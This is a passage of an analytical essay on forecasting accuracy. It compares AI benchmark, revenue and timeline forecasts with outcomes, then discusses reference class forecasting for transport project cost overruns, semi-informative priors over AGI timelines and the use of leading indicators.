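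The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend on what it predicts, even when the forecaster, the technology and the starting date are the same. Brooks was too pessimistic about the first city-wide driverless taxi service, at least on the common reading, but probably not about the spread to 50 cities. He argues that people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, publicity and large-scale deployment all move at the same speed. A company can show that its car works in one city long before it has the vehicles, support staff and permits for 50. The World Economic Forum's respondents made a similar mistake about how fast driverless cars would spread.

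AI can master intellectual tasks much faster than physical ones because a new model needs no factory or fleet. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that needs unpredictable insight, and suggested that because it was so old, a solution was probably not close. They gave no date, so this was not a failed forecast, but AI helped solve the problem 14 years later. In 2022, researchers predicted that several milestones were still years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months.

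It is harder to tell whether forecasters have become less optimistic over time. Most of the early forecasts are public statements by a few enthusiasts, while the 2016 forecasts come from a survey that collected probabilities. Michie's respondents, whose median estimate was 50 years, were not obviously more optimistic than researchers in later surveys. The forecasts about deployment came largely from companies that were selling cars or trying to impress investors. The change in the direction of error may therefore be due as much to who made the forecasts, and why, as to when they made them.

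## Forecasts of AI progress made since 2021

Many of the AI forecasts made since 2021 look only a year or two ahead. They often give a probability or a range for something that people measure anyway, such as a score on a published test. Forecasters have seen the results within months, and some have since made new forecasts on similar questions. If feedback delay were the main cause of bad technology forecasts, these forecasts should have improved quickly. Forecasts of test scores did become more accurate, but it is hard to show that this happened because forecasters learned from their mistakes. Other AI forecasts still overestimate progress in some cases and underestimate it in others.

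### Two rounds of benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

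| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered MATH and MMLU results this high almost impossible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without this limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

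The MATH result also depended on luck. The record jumped from about 7% to 50.3% when Google published its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, were close on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

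*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this as a case in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year. Steinhardt's evidence for that is weak. He judged the experts in the first year from hallway conversations, but in the second year he graded formal predictions that experts had volunteered. He suggests that these volunteers may have been better informed than their colleagues and had more reason to take care. The second round also had only two questions.

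### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some superforecasters and the others specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. On four of those 38, AI did much better than most participants expected.

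| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advances in language models raised all four results. A forecaster could have thought that fast progress was unlikely but would produce all four outcomes. The chance of all four could then be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. One period of unexpectedly fast progress can therefore cause many errors in the same direction, just as slow progress made the executives' promises about self-driving cars fail together.

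The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI and climate forecasts both looked about two years ahead, so neither general optimism about technology nor the length of the horizon explains why their errors ran in opposite directions. Carbon capture, like a driverless taxi service, depends on building equipment, which takes longer than releasing software.

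Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

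Some participants revised their forecasts in response to early results. In the first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. According to Steinhardt, they had missed the news. Their forecasts in the final stage were much higher but still too low. One participant cited Steinhardt's first round as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

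### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
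|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
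| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with some too high and others too low. However, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. Roughly two-thirds of respondents answered after this, so many had seen a large part of the year's progress on FrontierMath before they made their forecasts.

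The worst forecast error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4, the growth factor the median respondent expected, gives about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold. Even people who expected AI to surpass humans within a few years underestimated how much customers would spend on it.

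Respondents also underestimated some risks. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities, and respondents gave a median probability of 60% that the grade for hacking would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. OpenAI decides the grades itself, so respondents were partly predicting what the company would be willing to announce.

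Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated revenue, which she had expected to be about $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating progress on tests and overestimating how useful AI will be.

### Adoption and public promises

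*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51, so the events set in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

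The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its predictions. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight would raise the average to 75% and the median to 84%. The scenario's chart of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete also contained an error. Actual progress was 66% of the pace on the faulty chart, but 104% of the pace in a central version of the group's model.

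The scenario's errors also went in both directions. It overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, and it predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $18 billion a year when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It correctly predicted that AI agents that book trips and order food would struggle to find many users.

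Besides sales, adoption can be measured by how much work companies can hand over to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *AI 2027* implied tasks more than 100 times as long. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which real work often lacks, so a forecaster can be right about a benchmark and still be far too optimistic about what AI will do in an office.

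Public promises about AI have mostly been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of them. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The paper rates the first as mostly false and the second as false in any meaningful sense. It warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Company leaders also have an incentive to sound optimistic, because they need to attract investors and customers.

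The predictions that the collection marks as false were wrong by very different amounts. One commentator predicted that a model about as good as o3 could run on 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. This was close, because a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about as well as o3 in the fourth quarter. Another commentator predicted a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was about 37%.

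### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

So far, the people who forecast the next year best do not agree about the distant future, so others cannot look to them for a shared long-range forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Few of those questions were about AI. Luck would hide a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

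The 2025 survey had more relevant questions and produced a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Two AI Futures Project staff members with short timelines finished 10th and 16th out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

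The same article suggests that, on a naive reading, the world is on track for the forecasters' median date of 2030, because they were about right on benchmarks. But respondents who expected a later date predicted the benchmarks equally well, so the results support their date just as much. Two people who agree on next year's scores can disagree about what they mean. One might expect a system that solves hard coding problems to be close to replacing programmers, while the other might think the remaining parts of the job will take decades to automate.

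### Whether forecasters have learned

Benchmark forecasts were closer to the actual results in 2025 than in 2022. Both sets looked about a year ahead, so shorter horizons don't explain the improvement. The table below shows the actual gain on each test divided by the gain forecasters expected, so that tests with different starting scores can be compared. A ratio above 1 means that forecasters were too pessimistic. Where o3 changed a score, the table uses the score after o3.

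| Benchmark | Forecast for | Expected gain | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 7.5 |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 13 points | 24 points | 1.8 |
| Cybench | End of 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | End of 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench | End of 2025 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 16 points | 16.7 points | 1.0 |
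| SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.6 |

Much of the apparent improvement comes from the absence of another surprise as large as MATH. The error on Cybench was about as large as the one on MMLU. The MATH question was also unusually hard, because researchers had tried few models on the test and there was no trend to extend. The 2025 respondents were also different people from Hypermind's 2021 forecasters. They followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance fast, so they might have done better even without feedback. Measuring learning would require following the same people through several rounds of similar questions.

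Each edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit gives a score of 57%.

| Predictions made in | Graded | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Score with half credit |
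|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 58% |
| 2022–2025 | 39 | 17 | 10 | 12 | 56% |

The score has not risen over eight years of prompt feedback. The sample is small enough to hide a real improvement of 20 points, and the writers may have chosen harder predictions as they became more skilful. They say they prefer bold predictions to safe ones, so a score near 50% is not the same as guessing. They grade their own work and give no probabilities, so readers cannot tell from the record whether the writers' calibration has improved.

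The predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on products and company behaviour and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. The report attributes many of its misses to timing. For example, it predicted in 2023 that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which happened later. Those errors were optimistic, but its worst recent miss was a pessimistic prediction that investment in humanoid robots would tail off.

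Cotra's forecasts illustrate why even fast feedback may not help much. After being slightly too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, she made new predictions in January 2026. One was about AI models' "time horizons", which are estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The term does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks. The longest time horizon of any model was then just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40.

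Within two months a new model had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too low. That judgment may have been premature, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached only up to 27 hours by November, not far above her median. The comparison is rough because METR had by then introduced harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the estimates of human working time could move the measured time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62, so Cotra's forecast could look either too high or too low.

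She had also listed five tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five that she gave a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) estimated that such milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems achieved perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Moving every date earlier in response would improve the forecasts about mathematics but could make those about weddings worse.

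### Forecasts that are still open

Longer-range forecasts have also moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of researchers in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. They saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of all occupations, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions are so similar that their answers should be close, yet they were still 69 years apart. The wording of the question therefore had a larger effect on the forecasts than a year of unusually fast progress.

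The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the views of a standing panel. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The condition matters when comparing these dates with others, because a forecaster who held all the experts' median views would put the unconditional chance of AGI at 50% by about 2057.

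The panel also made a shorter-range forecast, which soon looked too cautious. In April and May it predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median year for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If the length doubled every four months, as it had on METR's earlier tasks, AI would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months.

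In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks a model completes half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler found that this rate changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, so it is more reliable than the estimates of task length. Progress is less clear on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

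The *AI 2027* team pushed back its AGI dates during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

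Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. This feedback came very quickly, but it was an uncertain estimate rather than an outcome. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how large the surprise was.

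Several of these forecasts can soon be checked. The successor to the 2025 survey closed in January 2026 and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and the effect of AI on research speed at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can be checked a year later, though it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong. The 2022 tournament's next questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

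## Using the record of similar projects: reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects the estimate for a new project using the errors in estimates for similar finished projects. For example, other governments have finished hundreds of railways, and researchers know how far many of them went over their cost estimates. A government planning a new railway can use those overruns to correct its own estimate without waiting for the railway to open. This helps only if the new railway resembles the old ones.

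### From past overruns to a budget

Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later.

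Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells this story and explains how to answer the same question with data. The planner chooses a class of comparable completed projects and works out what share of them overran by each percentage. The planner then decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the new estimate. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport published uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated this way.

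| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

If engineers estimate that a railway will cost £1,000 million, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of overrun should budget £1,400 million. The budget rises to £1,570 million for a 20% chance and £1,680 million for a 10% chance. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only with evidence that the team estimates costs significantly better than the teams in the reference class did.

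Forecasters apply the uplift to the base estimate, before adding any allowance for risk. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used the rail uplifts to review plans for a tram line in Edinburgh, the first recorded use of the method. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Uplifting the base cost gave £357 million for a 50% chance of overrun and £400 million, a 57% uplift, for a 20% chance, so Arup judged the promoter's total optimistic. Applying the 57% uplift to the £320 million would have counted some of the risk twice and given about £500 million.

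### Which projects count as similar

The forecast depends on the reference class, and planners can reasonably disagree about which to use. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), written by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, expanded the rail class from 46 projects to 355. The table shows what several classes imply for a £1,000 million estimate.

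| Reference class | Projects | Budget for a 50% chance of overrun | Budget for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 | 46 | £1,400 million | £1,570 million |
| Rail, 2020 | 355 | £1,190 million | £1,600 million |
| UK rail only, 2020 | 18 | £1,120 million | £1,680 million |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2020 | 117 | £1,200 million | £1,620 million |

The median overrun for rail fell from 40% to 19% when the reference class grew. If overruns are roughly normally distributed, chance could move the median of 46 such projects by only about 14 points either way, so the two classes probably contain different kinds of railway. The British class seems the closest match for a new British railway, but its figure for a 20% chance of overrun depends on about four projects with large overruns. Oxford Global Projects advises against using classes of fewer than 20 projects.

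Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method and repeatedly found that a narrow class of past projects is more similar to the new project but gives less reliable percentages. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) proposed giving the most similar past cases more weight. This avoids drawing a sharp boundary around the class, but someone still has to judge similarity.

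Planners also have to choose the right figure from the distribution. For a ministry that funds many projects, Flyvbjerg recommends the uplift that gives each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. However, the largest overruns are much bigger than the largest savings, so the average overrun in the 2020 rail class is 30%, compared with a median of 19%. A ministry that budgeted £1,190 million for each of 100 such railways would stay within budget on half of them but still overspend by about £11 billion in total. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends the average for economic appraisal.

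Oxford Global Projects also considered whether long projects need a separate reference class. Unlike the earlier studies of overruns and duration, it used the duration planners had expected, which is the forecast horizon. Average overruns rose from 13% for three-year projects to 20% for five-year projects and 30% for ten-year projects. The trend was no longer statistically significant after the analysts allowed for project type. Part of the trend may therefore arise because the types of project that take longest also overrun most, though the horizon itself could still have an effect.

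Estimates made at an earlier stage of planning have a longer horizon too. For rail, the median overrun was 19% at all three government review stages, but the uplift needed to limit the chance of overrun to 20% was 60% at the last stage, 77% at the middle one and 121% at the first. This would mean that a typical early estimate is no more optimistic than a late one but much more likely to be badly wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than these figures imply, because the uplift is 17 points higher at the middle stage than at the last, and 61 points higher at the first, for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and trains alike. This suggests that the analysts added a common allowance to every type. De Reyck and colleagues found that the median did change between early stages in a separate set of British rail projects.

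Old projects may also not represent new ones. The rail costs in the 2020 class run from 1964 to 2011, so even the newest were about nine years old. Overruns did not clearly fall over the decades, which is some reassurance, but a new construction method or type of contract could make the record misleading for years before enough projects had finished to show it. Classes of completed projects also leave out abandoned ones. That would have excluded 40% of the cases the curriculum expert remembered, and the share could be higher for new technologies.

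### Managers who think their project is unique

Some managers reject any comparison because they believe no other project is like theirs. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether this belief is associated with worse results. The managers of 219 completed IT projects rated, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 9). The estimated risk of an overrun of 76% or more rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. The researchers found no significant link with delays or benefits, but they had data on these for fewer projects.

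Truly unusual projects might overrun more because they are harder. To check this, the researchers looked for precedents for the 59 projects with ratings of seven or more, and found one for each. One manager gave the highest rating to installing standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic, although the company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other sites. But the researchers judged similarity from descriptions of what each project was meant to do, and those descriptions may leave out what made it difficult.

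A more serious weakness is that managers rated their projects after they had finished. Someone whose project cost twice its budget has a reason to call it unique, just as students blamed their late assignments on unusual events. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their statistics cannot rule out this bias. They think it unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because projects rated as more unique also tended to have complex software, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. However, those difficulties could have both raised the cost and made the project seem unique. Asking managers before work begins would give much better evidence.

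### Does the method improve accuracy?

Most tests of reference class forecasting are hindcasts on projects whose final costs are already known. Cantarelli and colleagues report mostly favourable results, with some important exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri (2016) tested the method on 420 public buildings in Turkey and found that it gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, while regression did better once a design existed. This suggests that past projects help most when planners know little about the new one, as is usual at long horizons. Fridgeirsson (2016) studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for the method, because estimates were already fairly accurate.

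Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) compared the forecast errors of 25 Hong Kong road projects with those of 863 similar projects. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the comparison supported using reference class forecasting. The comparison does not show whether Hong Kong's budgets became more accurate after planners began to use the method.

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasts would have stopped some dams that were not worth building, but also some that were, without improving the overall return. An uplift raises every estimate in a class by the same percentage. It can correct the average error, and so improve calibration, without helping a bank tell good dams from bad ones.

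Hindcasts can also make the method look more accurate than it is. An uplift calculated to cover 80% of a class will cover 80% of those same projects by construction, so a fair test needs projects that the researchers left out of the calculation. Even then, a hindcast cannot show how planners behave when they know that someone will raise their estimates.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied projects that governments had budgeted using reference class forecasting. Costs overran by an average of 38% in 50 British public projects from before 2003, when the Treasury began requiring the method, and by 5% in 39 transport projects approved afterwards and completed before 2019. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because 35 of the later projects were roads, while the earlier projects were more varied. In the Department for Transport's 2020 data,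 British roads cost on average 20% more than their estimates before any uplift. Adding the standard 15% uplift to every estimate would cut that overrun to about 4% (1.20/1.15 ≈ 1.04), close to the 4.7% overrun on Park's roads. The uplift alone could therefore account for the result, without any improvement in the engineers' own estimates.

Park also compared the budgets' stated chances of success with the results. The British government aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the 39 projects did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The US government aimed for 70% on 68 transport projects, but only 53% stayed within budget. American planners had set those budgets using computer simulations of the risks instead of reference classes. So the British budgets were roughly calibrated and the American ones were overconfident, though the countries may differ in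 other ways. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over it. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

Themsen (2019) followed one Danish project worth billions of kroner and found that reference class forecasting did not improve the project's estimates, because people with their own interests still shaped the figures. De Reyck and colleagues supported using the method for early planning in Britain. They asked for tests on projects outside the reference classes and for a comparison of predictions with actual costs since 2004. They could not repeat the analysis because the project data were confidential.

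### How people may respond to an uplift

Teams may spend whatever money they have. Suppose a railway could be built for £1,200 million, but its builders spend the full £1,400 million budget because it is available. The forecast would look perfect in a study of accuracy, despite the £200 million wasted. Flyvbjerg recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and incentives to control costs. A ministry can also give the builders a lower target and release the reserve only when a genuine problem arises. The median British project in Park's data finished about 5% under budget, so teams do not always spend everything, although some of those projects might have cost less with a smaller budget.

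Estimators may also lower the starting figure. A sponsor who needs a price of £1,000 million to win approval, and who expects a 40% uplift, can submit an estimate of £714 million. If the railway then costs £1,400 million, it will have overrun its starting figure by 96%. Adding such projects to the class would raise the uplift and expose the tactic, but only after the railways open. During a ten-year project, many other sponsors could do the same, so delayed feedback weakens the correction as well as the original forecast.

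Park's results suggest that British road planners did not fully offset the uplift, though they may have offset part of it. Full offsetting would have kept average overruns at around 20%, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the average in Park's sample is about 18%. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team produce the estimate and an independent team check its assumptions and apply the uplift. Without such checks, the method works best for people who want an accurate answer, because a sponsor who is deliberately understating costs has no reason to welcome it.

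### Technologies without close precedents

When no close class exists, a more distant one can still set a lower limit on the risk of overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a Swedish official who needed to know the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power stations, something almost nobody had done as a planned programme. Consultants had estimated a lower risk of overrun than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this implausible, because builders have far more experience with roads. He used the transport overruns as a minimum and planned to revise the figure as countries gained experience with decommissioning.

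In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely AGI was by the end of 2036, given only how much time and effort researchers had spent on it since 1956 and that they had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, then after n failures the chance in the next year is 1/(X + n). This is a variant of the rule in Dawid's example, where the forecaster starts at 50%. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years to go, the chance of success by 2036 is

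16 / (X + 79)

A starting value of 50%, where X is 2, gives 20%. Davidson rejected that starting value because no one should have thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year. He used four reference classes to choose a more reasonable one.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
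| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, whereas changing the rail class in the earlier example moved the budget for a 20% chance of overrun by only about 7%. Forecasters who agreed on a class could still differ this widely, because the first row alone covers the whole range. Davidson considered that class the most relevant and based its figures partly on 11 past advances that had taken a median of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so he lowered his cautious estimate to allow for failures missing from the sample.

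The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. With Davidson's central assumptions, counting calendar years gives a 4% chance by 2036, counting growth in research work gives 8%, and counting growth in computing power gives 15%. The last two are higher because he expected research work and computing power to grow quickly, so more trials would occur in the years after 2020. Combining the approaches, he estimated about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

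A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and so cannot have a sensible probability. A reply cited Davidson's argument that assuming repeated trials makes little difference and that most of the result comes from the reference classes. This defends the mathematics, but the result still depends on comparisons that Davidson himself calls fairly weak.

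He meant the figure as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence. The model's estimate changes very slowly. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but a forecaster who counts only whether AGI has arrived would treat those years as six more failures.

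## Replacing a distant question with nearer ones

A forecaster who wants to learn from recent AI progress has to decide which earlier events would make AGI more or less likely by a given date. For any question ten or more years ahead, a forecaster can likewise choose events whose outcomes will be known within one to three years, estimate how each outcome should change the distant forecast, and revise it as the results come in. This gives quick feedback on the near forecasts, but usually none on whether the near events are related to the distant one as assumed.

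### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is an event or measurement that tends to come before the outcome of interest. Suppose that in late 2026 the energy agency asks whether a new type of battery will power most new electric cars by 2038, and an analyst gives this a 30% chance. As an indicator, the analyst chooses whether any carmaker will be selling a model with the new battery by the end of 2028. The analyst thinks this has a 70% chance if the battery is going to dominate by 2038 and a 30% chance if it isn't. In 100 such cases, the analyst would expect these results:

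| | Battery dominates by 2038 | Battery does not dominate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale by 2028 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| No model on sale | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

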